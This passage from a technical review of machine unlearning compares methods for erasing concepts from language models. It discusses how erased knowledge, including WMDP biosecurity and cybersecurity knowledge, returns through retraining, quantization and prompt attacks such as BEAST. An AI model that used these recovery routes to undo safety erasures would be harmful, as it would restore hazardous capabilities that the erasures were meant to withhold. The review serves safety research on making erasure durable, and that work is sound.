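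On Llama, RMU matched PISCES on everything except robustness to relearning. PISCES was more robust than both competing methods on both models, although relearning still restored more than half of the original accuracy. MEMIT and AlphaEdit did worse overall, and on Gemma both reduced the MMLU score to about 57 percent of its original level.

A model edited to suppress a concept can still give a plausible answer, but about a related subject instead. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked an edited Gemma model which area of a golf course contains the cup, it replied that the ball goes into the "pocket" of a pool table.

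### Do broader concepts need more directions?

For Gemma, PISCES used between 4 and 17 features per concept. These are six of the eleven, again with scores as percentages of the original:

| Concept | Features | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Rome | 4 | 2.7 | 76.7 | 100.0 |
| Harry Potter | 5 | 4.5 | 78.5 | 97.3 |
| Uranium | 7 | 36.8 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| Golf | 9 | 3.8 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
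| Baseball | 13 | 13.6 | 94.4 | 99.8 |
| Guns | 17 | 8.0 | 64.5 | 84.9 |

The number of features did not grow with the breadth of the concept. Erasing ancient Rome, which covers centuries of politics, war and art, took fewer features than erasing golf. But the count depends on how the autoencoder divides up the model's knowledge and which features the researchers accept. For uranium, the autoencoder had only features for broader subjects such as nuclear technology, and the model kept more than a third of its original accuracy after the erasure.

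MMLU scores tended to be lower when there were more features (a correlation of −0.64 across the eleven concepts). Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute this to accumulated autoencoder errors, so the correlation doesn't show that broad concepts share more directions with other knowledge.

The other methods don't settle the question either. Lizzo and Heck expected that the rank UNLEARN needs would vary slightly with task complexity, but they tested different ranks on only two similar question-answering tasks. A better test would be to train models on 100 or 1,000 invented facts about one subject, then measure how many directions researchers must set to zero before the facts disappear and stay gone after relearning.

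The number of features needed to suppress a concept does not always show where most of its facts are stored. PISCES edits only the MLPs, but some knowledge may be in the attention heads or the token embeddings. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) edits the embeddings directly. Suppressing nine golf features reduced Gemma's accuracy on golf to 3.8 percent of its original level. Fine-tuning on golf texts that did not contain the answers brought it back to 77 percent, so most of the facts had probably survived the edit.

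## What a low-rank erasure leaves in the model

A LoRA adapter suppresses knowledge that remains in the model's original weights. Training leaves the original matrix W frozen and changes only B and A, so the erased model computes with W + BA. Subtracting BA restores W, and with it everything the model knew, apart from tiny rounding errors. Cha and colleagues' variant is an exception because it moves part of W into the adapter before training starts.

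Any training adds some ΔW to the weights, and anyone who kept the original weights can undo it, so being reversible doesn't make an adapter more superficial than full training. An adapter only makes the record of the change smaller. The more important measure is how much someone can recover from the erased model alone, without the adapter or the original weights.

Merging the adapter means storing W + BA as a single matrix and deleting B and A. The model behaves as it did before merging, but nobody can subtract the adapter without a copy of it or of W. Merging gives little protection for a model such as Zephyr, since anyone can download the original. In Gandikota and colleagues' Zephyr, most of the model also keeps its original weights after merging, because only layers 4 to 7 have adapters.

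Merging may make an erasure more fragile in one respect. Quantization rounds a model's weights to save memory, and it could round away the small changes that BA makes to each weight. A separate adapter can keep its full precision. Xiao and colleagues mention earlier evidence that quantization can restore erased knowledge, but that evidence isn't specific to adapters.

Activations in the erased Zephyr also suggest that much of the model still works as it did. On text about the erased subjects, the size of the activations was abnormal in the early layers but returned to normal in the middle layers, whereas after RMU it stayed abnormal throughout. Gandikota and colleagues infer that ELM alters the early processing of the concept and preserves later text prediction. The near-chance probe results don't show whether the weights still hold the facts, because probes use only activations.

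### How much returned after further training

Gandikota and colleagues trained the erased Zephyr on the original forget texts and tested it again:

| WMDP subject | Original (%) | After ELM (%) | After further training (%) | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 64.4 | 29.7 | 42.2 | 36% |
| Cybersecurity | 44.3 | 27.2 | 29.4 | 13% |

They conclude that retraining can bring back erased knowledge "but it is harder", but they don't compare it with retraining the full-rank version or a model that never knew the subject. The 12.5-point rise in biosecurity may include facts that the model learned afresh from the forget texts, in which case the rise overstates how much knowledge the erasure left. More or better-tuned training might also have recovered more, so 42.2 percent isn't an upper limit.

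Xiao and colleagues used a test that mostly distinguishes knowledge the model kept through erasure from knowledge it learned in retraining. They split the forget set into two parts with as little information in common as possible and erased both. They retrained the model on one part, 80 percent of the data, and tested it on the other. RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on cybersecurity questions from 57.6 to 28.7 percent. Retraining raised it to 54.6 percent, recovering about 90 percent of the loss, although the model had not seen the tested facts again. The model must have kept most of those facts, or at least most of what it needed to work out the answers.

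### Why training on some facts can restore others

Take the 100 virus facts from the earlier example, now stored in a single matrix W. The key for fact i is again c + eᵢ, the direction that all the facts share plus one of its own, with all these directions at right angles. Two erasures can each shift every fact's output by a vector of length one:

- A shared erasure uses ΔW = bcᵀ, which has rank one and shifts every output by the same vector b.
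- A separate erasure uses ΔW = b₁e₁ᵀ + b₂e₂ᵀ + … + b₁₀₀e₁₀₀ᵀ, which has rank 100 and shifts each output in its own perpendicular direction.

Suppose someone then retrains the matrix on 80 of the facts, by gradient descent on the squared error, until their outputs are correct again. Each step changes only how the matrix acts on the span of the 80 training keys, so retraining cancels the effect of ΔW within that span and leaves its effect on orthogonal directions unchanged. For a key c + eⱼ not used in retraining, the component orthogonal to the span contains 1/81 of c and all of eⱼ.

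| | Shared erasure | Separate erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of ΔW | 1 | 100 |
| Squared norm of ΔW | 1 | 100 |
| Erasing shift left on the 80 retrained facts | 0 | 0 |
| Erasing shift left on each of the other 20 | 1/81 | all of it |

Retraining on 80 facts undoes 99 percent of the shared erasure for the other 20 as well. The separate erasure remains in place for those 20, but its squared norm is 100 times that of the shared erasure, so by the earlier formula for average disturbance, it disturbs random inputs 100 times as much. If an erasure does little damage because it relies on a direction that all the target facts share, that also makes it easy to reverse.

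A rank-4 adapter on this matrix could not shift each of the 100 facts in its own direction, so the facts would have to share directions. Full training can give each fact its own direction but doesn't have to. RMU, for example, pushes the activations on all hazardous text towards one random vector. A real erasure also acts through several matrices with nonlinear steps between them, so the percentages would not apply to it.

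### Dominant and minor components

Something similar happens in the activations of real models. Xiao and colleagues took the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set and measured how far retraining reversed the erasure along each one:

recovery = (change that retraining undid) / (change that the erasure made)

Recovery was often above 90 percent along the dominant components, where activations vary most, and much lower along the minor ones. They explain this with a simplified model of training, in which recovery along a component with variance σ² after T steps is about

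1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is now a constant. Suppose a minor component has one hundredth of a dominant component's variance. When retraining has reversed 95 percent of the change along the dominant component, it has reversed only 3 percent along the minor one, which needs 100 times as many steps to catch up.

The derivation is rough because it assumes that a training step on one text shifts the activations for every other text by about the same amount, which would make selective erasure impossible. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the formula.

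Based on this, they developed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the mean and the strongest components from the activations before computing the erasure loss. They combined it with two losses, RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking trains the MLP outputs to be at right angles to their original values. They also tried both with Sondej and Yang's CIR, which removes common directions from the gradient.

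| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | MMLU (%) | After erasure (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
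| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MCU alone hardly slowed recovery. Added to CIR, it lowered the final score by another 5.6 to 7.2 points, so avoiding the dominant components seems to help but is far from a complete solution. Xiao and colleagues emphasize the gap between the scores before and after retraining (the last two columns), which exaggerates the gain. For MLP Breaking with CIR, MCU narrowed this gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that came from a higher score before retraining.

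Another test held the number of removed directions at 32. After retraining, the score was 31.6 percent when the strongest directions had been removed, 36.9 percent when they came from the middle of the ranking, and 37.6 percent when they were chosen at random. The last two scores match the result without MCU, so the number of directions removed does not explain the effect on its own. The effect was less consistent on biosecurity. Removing two directions left a score of 36.7 percent after retraining, worse than the 29.7 percent without MCU, while removing four left 24.3 percent.

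Xiao and colleagues found that erasure mostly changed the dominant components, whichever loss they used, so erasure with an adapter trained on such a loss should be vulnerable to retraining. Erasure by training all the model's weights should be vulnerable too, because the pattern seems to come from the loss and the activations. Erasure with an adapter trained on the MCU loss might last longer, at least when there are few facts to erase.

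### Knowledge in the token embeddings

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* directly tests how well an adapter's erasure survives retraining. One of its baselines, CRISP, trains a LoRA adapter to suppress sparse-autoencoder features that are active on text about the target concept. The study erased 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, then fine-tuned each model on paragraphs that discussed the erased concept but left out the answers to the test questions.

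On Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the targeted concepts from 84.4 to 36.9 percent. Fine-tuning brought it back to 76 percent, recovering 82 percent of the drop. With RMU, which trains a few layers without adapters, accuracy fell to 22.8 percent and returned to 70 percent, recovering 77 percent of the drop. CRISP's adapter gave no visible protection against fine-tuning, but the two methods use different training objectives, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

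The study suggests that knowledge returns so easily partly because most erasure methods change only the MLPs. The embedding table, which turns each token into its first vector, also contains information about concepts. The study's method, EMBER, edits this table in three steps:

1. It takes the embeddings of all tokens in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and approximates them as sums of 100 or 200 shared features. Each feature may involve only 1 percent of the tokens.
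2. It keeps features that are at least twice as strong, on average, in tokens found only in the concept sentences as in tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then checks whether each feature fits the concept.
3. It subtracts these features from the embeddings of the concept's tokens.

| Accuracy on the concept (%), after erasure → after retraining | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
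| Original | 73.3 | 84.4 |
| CRISP | 32.9 → 55 | 36.9 → 76 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 29.2 → 42 | 26.9 → 52 |
| RMU | 43.4 → 56 | 22.8 → 70 |
| RMU + EMBER | 29.9 → 47 | 22.2 → 47 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 37.7 → about 44 | 29.1 → 35 |

SNMF, the study's own method for editing MLP weights, removes concept features without fine-tuning. On Llama, SNMF and EMBER together limited accuracy after retraining to 35 percent, compared with 70 to 76 percent for the older methods alone. EMBER accounts for only part of this difference, because switching the MLP method also contributed.

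EMBER found between one and seven features per concept, so its change to the embedding table has a rank of at most seven. An erasure that resists retraining can therefore include a very low-rank change, if that change is in the right place and direction.

It is less clear that EMBER works by removing stored facts. Subtracting a feature once removes the whole contribution the factorization found. The edits tested in the study went up to 200 times that amount, and forgetting kept improving until about 50 times. Such a large edit may stop the model from recognizing the concept's name, so it can't look up facts stored elsewhere. Retraining would then have to move the embeddings a long way back.

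The direction of the edit does matter. Adding random noise to the same tokens, scaled to match EMBER's edits, left Llama's accuracy at 76.9 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for EMBER alone. The edit can also separate two meanings of a word. After EMBER and SNMF erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry, but it responded to a question about the main character in "Harry Potter" by asking for more context.

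Adapters may also benefit less from sharpness-aware minimization, another proposed defence. It trains a model so that small weight changes affect the loss less, which should make an erasure harder to undo. It changed CRISP's and RMU's accuracy after retraining by only about one point. The study's explanation is that this defence works better when the erasure can change more parameters.

### Other formats and other languages

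Knowledge can also reappear without retraining. When *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* tuned CRISP to suppress open-ended answers about eight of the concepts, Llama's accuracy on such questions fell from 74.5 to 13.8 percent. On multiple-choice versions of those questions, the model still scored 61.0 percent, down from 86.2 before the erasure but above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The adapter had mostly stopped the model from producing the answers, but the model could still recognize many of them.

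Lizzo and Heck call this kind of result behavioural forgetting, meaning that a model appears to have forgotten when tested on one set of questions. They contrast it with inaccessibility, where nobody can recover the information by any of a stated set of methods, such as paraphrase, translation or retraining. Testing can make inaccessibility more plausible but can't prove it.

Erasure in English with UNLEARN, a low-rank method, passed the forgetting test in romanized Hindi but failed it in Hindi script. Poor translation is an unlikely cause, because bilingual reviewers approved 96.5 percent of a sample in Hindi script and 94.3 percent in romanized Hindi. How well forgetting carried over to other languages also varied by model, and often by the language used for the erasure.

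However, failing this test doesn't prove that the facts are still accessible. The test checks whether the erased model's answers are statistically distinguishable from those of a model that never trained on the facts, so a badly damaged model can easily fail too. In Lizzo and Heck's English results, gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's utility to zero, and the model still failed by an enormous margin. Counting correct answers in each language would help show whether the Hindi-script failure reflects remaining knowledge, damaged answers or both.

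Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM only in English, which is too narrow a test. EMBER's edits to English tokens would not suppress a concept when someone asks about it using tokens from another language.

### What a partial erasure is worth

An erasure that someone can partly reverse may still be useful when users can only send prompts to a company's model, because they can't subtract an adapter or retrain the weights. ELM held up well against the prompt attacks that Gandikota and colleagues tried. One was BEAST, a fast automated search for text that makes a model answer a blocked question, and it did not extract the erased information. These attacks used few prompts, so other attacks might still succeed.

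Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, but this takes computing power, skill and suitable texts. In the EMBER experiments, the retraining texts restored much of the knowledge even though they did not contain the answers. Retraining may therefore be useful to more than just people who already have detailed texts on a dangerous subject, who have less need for the model's help. Xiao and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless tasks can undo an erasure, so recovery may even be accidental.

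The value of a partial erasure also depends on its purpose. If a model reveals a person's home address once, the erasure has failed for that person. For hazardous biology, an attacker needs many pieces of reliable information, so the ELM model might be less helpful than the original even after retraining, when it scores 42.2 percent compared with the original's 64.4, though a multiple-choice test can't measure how much less. Gandikota and colleagues warn that a low score could create a false sense of security and recommend using erasure alongside other safeguards.

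A better test of how hard the subject is to recover would compare the erased model with one trained from scratch without it. If both needed the same amount of training on the subject to reach a given score, the erasure would have left little that helps an attacker. If the erased model needed only a tenth as much, the erasure would provide little of the protection it appeared to.

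## Whether the place where an edit works is the place where the fact is stored

Gandikota and colleagues' adapters erased knowledge best on early layers, and rank 4 was enough. To conclude that the models kept this knowledge in their early layers and in few directions, we must also assume that an edit works best where the model stores the fact.

An edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact, because a transformer adds up the outputs of many layers. A change in one layer can cancel what another contributes or prevent it from contributing at all. Some researchers have estimated where a trained model stores each fact and checked whether edits work better there. Others have run this test on facts they wrote into chosen weights, so that they knew the location in advance.

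### How causal tracing works

Meng and colleagues chose the layers for ROME with causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. They run the model normally and save its activations. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
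3. They repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer they put back the activation from the normal run. The later layers then continue from there.
4. They record how much of the lost probability returns, and repeat this for every token and layer.

The tracing effect is the share of the loss that the restored activation brings back:

effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

If restoring an activation raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.47, the effect would be about 0.5.

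Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, so the method locates a fact only roughly. It also locates the fact in activations rather than weights. A large effect around layer 15 means the MLP outputs there carry information about Seattle, but these outputs depend on the outputs of earlier layers.

### Tracing hardly predicts where edits succeed

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly. ROME and MEMIT usually edit between layers 4 and 9, but many of the facts had their largest tracing effects elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If the premise is right, an edit should work better at a layer where the fact has a large tracing effect.

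"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested whether edits work better at layers with larger causal tracing effects. It used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default, success averaged 99 percent, but it was slightly lower for facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

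They then measured how much of the variation in success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

These two figures make the result look stronger than it is. ROME's success averaged more than 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the failures at the last layer.

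The other tests are more informative because success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasure, which lowers the probability of the correct answer. The choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when fine-tuning taught the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely copies the tracing procedure. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for another set of facts, and for a different localization method that sets activations to zero.

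Some layers are therefore good places to edit almost any fact, including facts that tracing locates in other layers. Gandikota and colleagues' comparison of adapters on different layers shows how well erasure works at each layer, but not where Zephyr stored its knowledge of biosecurity.

Hase and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that an edit at one layer can "override" the information that other layers add. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing may also be a poor measure of storage, in which case its failure to predict edit success is weak evidence against the premise. A better test would use facts whose location is known.

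### Erasing facts from weights that never learned them

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, built such a test with TOFU's invented authors and the MLP value vectors:

1. They fine-tuned a model on 90 percent of TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers, leaving out the other 400.
2. They picked a random 10 percent of the model's value vectors and trained these alone on the 400 missing answers.
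3. They picked another random 10 percent that did not overlap with the first.
4. They erased the 400 answers twice from the same starting model, once by changing only the vectors that had learned them and once by changing only the others.

To avoid comparing runs that had stopped at different points, they blended the weights of the original and erased models in 21 proportions. They plotted forgetting against retention for these blends and measured the area under the curve, so a higher score means a better trade-off. These are the averages over five random seeds:

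| Erasure method | Llama-3.1-8B, vectors that learned the facts | Llama-3.1-8B, other vectors | OLMo2-7B, vectors that learned the facts | OLMo2-7B, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Preference training towards "I don't know" | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

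Erasing the facts where the model had learned them was better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. A second score, which compared forgetting when the model kept 95 percent of its utility, gave no clear winner either. All the p-values were above 0.3. No gap in the table is larger than 0.007, but these results don't prove that the two locations are equally good.

One possible objection is that these methods train on the model's final output or on a random target, so they don't specify what the weights should return to. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each layer's MLP output to match the output of the same layer in the model that had never seen the 400 answers. The other vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as the vectors that had learned the facts.

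For example, suppose a question activates neuron 1 with strength 2 and neuron 2 with strength 1. Learning the answer added a vector d to neuron 1's value, which shifts the layer's output by 2d. Subtracting 2d from neuron 2's value cancels the shift, although the learned change is still in neuron 1. But it also shifts the output by −2d for any input that activates neuron 2 with strength 1 and doesn't activate neuron 1. In each layer of the Llama model, about 1,400 neurons were available for such corrections, so training could probably find combinations that had little effect on other questions.

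Lee and colleagues also tested three published methods for finding the weights to edit. Changing a random 10 percent of the value vectors gave a better trade-off than changing the 10 percent that any of them ranked highest. On Llama, random selection scored 0.529 and the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. In follow-up tests, one of the methods, WAGLE, beat random selection by 0.005 on the area score in two settings but did worse on the second score in both.

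The controlled experiment is strong evidence that erasure doesn't have to change the weights that learned a fact. It isn't evidence about early or late layers, however, because both sets of vectors were spread at random through the whole model. The model also learned the facts through brief fine-tuning, and Lee and colleagues didn't test how easily the erased answers returned.

### Layers that look facts up

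Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the best case for localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that erasure should target the components that look up a fact, and that causal tracing often instead picks components that turn the fact into an answer.

Their main data set lists 1,567 athletes and the sport each one plays. To find the lookup components, they trained linear classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they took the MLPs in these layers as the lookup components. In Gemma-7B, causal tracing and a faster approximation called attribution patching gave higher scores to later MLPs.

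They then trained different sets of components to forget the sport of every basketball player. Apart from MMLU, the scores show how often the model still gave the right sport:

| Components trained | Original prompt (%) | Multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
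| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

With attribution patching, the model stopped giving the answer to the original prompt but still chose it in 77 percent of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup components suppressed the answer in both formats. Training the whole model did nearly as well, so fact lookup's advantage over the tracing methods comes mostly from the tracing methods' poor performance.

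The relearning results follow a similar pattern. Guo and colleagues changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, retrained the model on the correct sports of half of them, and tested it on the other half. As much as 63 percent of the lost knowledge returned when they had edited components chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent for the fact-lookup components. But they note in an appendix that editing the whole model, all MLPs or random components was competitive with editing the fact-lookup components on this test. On facts from CounterFact, accuracy after relearning was at most 7 percent whichever components they had edited, so the test showed little difference between them.

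In the edited models, the classifiers could still read the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy after edits guided by tracing, but mostly could not after edits to the lookup layers. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because an edit in a late layer can't change the activations before it. The result explains why late edits are fragile, since the early activations can still lead to the answer by another route, but it is weaker evidence that early weights store the fact.

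These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit changes the model's answer to a prompt. On the prompts used for training, nearly all of Guo and colleagues' edits also worked about equally well. The location of the edit mattered when they changed the prompt format or retrained the model.

The layers Guo and colleagues identified include layers 4 to 7, where ELM's adapters worked best on Zephyr. This overlap gives some support to the claim that early layers look up facts. It doesn't support the claim that the facts have low rank, because Guo and colleagues trained whole matrices. In their analysis of CounterFact edits, the lookup components contained 1.13 billion parameters.

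### Facts written into known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) wrote personal data into known weights during continued pretraining, which is closer than brief fine-tuning to how models normally learn facts. They used two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The data described 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

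They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 percent of the model's individual weights, with no overlap between groups. None of these weights came from the input embeddings, the normalization layers or the last two transformer layers. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change all weights. The procedure is closely related to the selective gradient masking that Wybitul and colleagues used.

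With only 1 or 2 percent of the weights per group, neither model memorized enough of the data for the tests. The models memorized about as much when Boglioni and colleagues assigned whole attention heads and MLP neurons instead of scattered weights.

They then fine-tuned the last two layers to answer questions and kept only the people whose details the model could recite. Three groups formed the forget set and three formed the retain set, so an ideal erasure would change only the 15 percent of weights assigned to the forget groups.

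To score how well a method targets these weights, they gave every weight a number based on how much the erasure changed it, whether the change reversed what the weight had learned, or both. The targeting score is the probability that a random forget-group weight has a higher number than a random weight outside that group. A score of 0.5 means the method doesn't favour the forget-group weights, and 1 means it separates them perfectly from the rest. For each method, they reported the highest score from the three ways of numbering the weights.

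They tested three existing methods. SimNPO is a newer form of negative preference optimization and can change every weight. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to update. AlphaEdit, the null-space editing method, changed MLP matrices in layers 4 to 8. For comparison, an "oracle" trained with gradient difference but could change only the weights that held the forget set. These are the results for email addresses:

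| Model and method | Forget-set tokens still correct (%) | Retain-set tokens correct (%) | Change in MMLU (points) | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B, oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
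| 7B, SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B, oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

SimNPO and MemFlex removed most of the email addresses from the 7B model, although they changed the weights that held those addresses little or no more than other weights. Successful erasure is therefore poor evidence of where facts are stored. A method that changes every weight equally scores 0.5, so a score near 0.5 doesn't mean that a method missed the right weights.

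The oracle erased as much as any other method in the table and did little damage. Part of this advantage may come from the experiment's design, because the retained people's details were stored in other weights that the oracle could not change. An ordinary model may not separate facts this way, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that its storage may not be very localized.

### Whether erasing the right weights lasts longer

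Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the erased details. They fine-tuned each model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorized, then asked it 200 times about each of the 100 people in the forget set. A person counted as leaked if the model gave the correct detail at least once.

The oracle leaked email addresses for the fewest people, SimNPO for more, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit for many. But the oracle and SimNPO were equally resistant to leaking phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model, an exception that remains unexplained. SimNPO and the oracle often leaked details about the same people, which suggests that some details are hard to erase with either method.

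The oracle therefore resisted recovery better in most comparisons, but this doesn't prove that location matters. The recovery procedure follows the earlier instruction tuning, which trained adapters on only the last two layers, so it tests whether those layers can learn to read out what remains. An attacker who retrained the whole model might recover more.

The comparison also lacks a control for location, because the oracle differs from SimNPO in its loss as well as in the weights it can change. A fair control would use the oracle's loss on a random 15 percent of the other weights. Lee and colleagues had such a control and found no benefit from erasing facts where the model had learned them, but they didn't try to recover the facts. Combining the two experiments would show whether erasure lasts longer when it changes the weights where the model learned the fact.

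### Few weights, few layers and few directions

LACUNA's data sits in a small share of the weights, but that does not make it low-rank. A change to scattered weights generally has high rank. For example, changing only the 4,096 weights on the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can be a full-rank change, although it touches just 0.02 percent of the matrix. A rank-one change usually alters every weight.

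Low-rank changes don't fit well inside LACUNA's scattered sets of weights. In a rank-one change, all nonzero rows have their nonzero entries in the same columns. If a set contains a random 5 percent of the weights, two rows both have weights from the set in only about 10 of the 4,096 columns, so a rank-one change that used both rows could alter only about 20 weights.

A low-rank edit can still silence a fact stored in this way. Suppose that a fact has key a and should add a vector b to the matrix's output, and that every entry of both vectors is either 1/64 or −1/64. Both then have length one. To store the fact in a random 5 percent of the matrix, add 20bᵢaⱼ to each chosen weight. Each row has about 205 chosen weights, so the output for the key shifts by approximately

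20 × (205/4,096) × b ≈ b

Now subtract the rank-one matrix baᵀ from the whole matrix:

| | Change that stores the fact | Edit that silences it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | 0.84 million | 16.8 million |
| Rank | Almost certainly full | 1 |
| Squared norm | 20 | 1 |
| Shift in the output for the key | About b | −b |

The edit cancels most of the shift, but about 7 percent remains because the number of chosen weights varies slightly from row to row. Each weight that stores the fact still keeps 95 percent of what was added to it. A targeting score based only on the size of the changes would be exactly 0.5, because the edit changes every weight by the same amount. A score based on direction could still detect the weights that store the fact, since the edit moves each of them slightly back toward its earlier value.

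The fact here occupies few weights and many directions. Someone who inferred how it is stored from the edit, which changes many weights along one direction, would be wrong about both the number of weights and the number of directions.

Storing a fact in few layers is different from storing it in few weights or few directions. A fact could occupy a single layer and still involve all of that layer's weights and directions, or it could occupy one direction in every layer. Hase and colleagues and Guo and colleagues provide evidence about layers, while Lee and colleagues and LACUNA provide evidence about sets of neurons and weights. None of the four experiments varied the number of directions in which a model stored its facts, so they can't support the low-rank part of the inference.

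### What an early adapter may be doing instead

An adapter on early layers could erase a concept without changing the stored facts in at least two ways. It could block retrieval by altering the subject's vector so that it no longer produces a match in later layers. Or later layers could still retrieve the facts, but the adapter's own contribution would outweigh them.

For Zephyr, blocking seems more likely than overriding. If later layers still retrieved the facts, the activations should have contained traces of them, but Gandikota and colleagues' probes did little better than chance at every layer. The size of the activations had also returned to normal by the middle layers, so the adapter probably doesn't override the later layers' output by adding a very large vector. Neither observation is conclusive, because linear probes can miss information and a small vector can also change an answer.

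Probes can't distinguish blocked retrieval from removal, and restoring the original activations after layer 7 wouldn't distinguish them either. The erased model's later layers are unchanged, so they would produce the original answers whether the early layers had stored the facts or only helped to find them.

Some evidence suggests that other erasure methods mostly suppress facts. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified vectors in two models' weights that seemed to encode particular concepts. Existing erasure methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Directly removing the vectors took away the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks. But researchers had to find the vectors first, and Boglioni and colleagues point out that using such vectors to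 judge an erasure is circular. The comparison shows whether the erasure and the method that found the vectors agree on where the knowledge is, and they could both be wrong.

LACUNA's AlphaEdit results avoid this problem because the location of the facts was known. In the 7B model, the personal data was spread over 30 of the 32 layers. AlphaEdit changed only five layers, but the share of correct tokens fell to 37.1 percent for email addresses and 14.3 percent for driver's licence numbers. An edit to a few early layers can therefore suppress facts that are mostly stored elsewhere. However, the share of correct tokens on the retain set also fell, to 69.2 and 40.8 percent, so some of the forgetting may be general damage.

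Early adapters may also work better because they come first. A change in layer 5 alters the input to every later layer, whereas by layer 28 attention has already moved much of the information about the subject to the end of the prompt. Early adapters would then have an advantage even if a model stored its facts evenly across all layers. The smaller overlap between keys in early layers could add to this advantage.

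A direct test would be to use LACUNA's procedure to write one set of facts only into early layers and a similar set only into late layers, then erase both with rank-4 adapters on layers 4 to 7. If the adapters removed both sets equally well, the success of an early adapter would not show which layers hold the facts. Retraining the whole model afterwards would show whether the late-layer facts return sooner than the early-layer ones, as they should if the adapters had only stopped the model from retrieving them.
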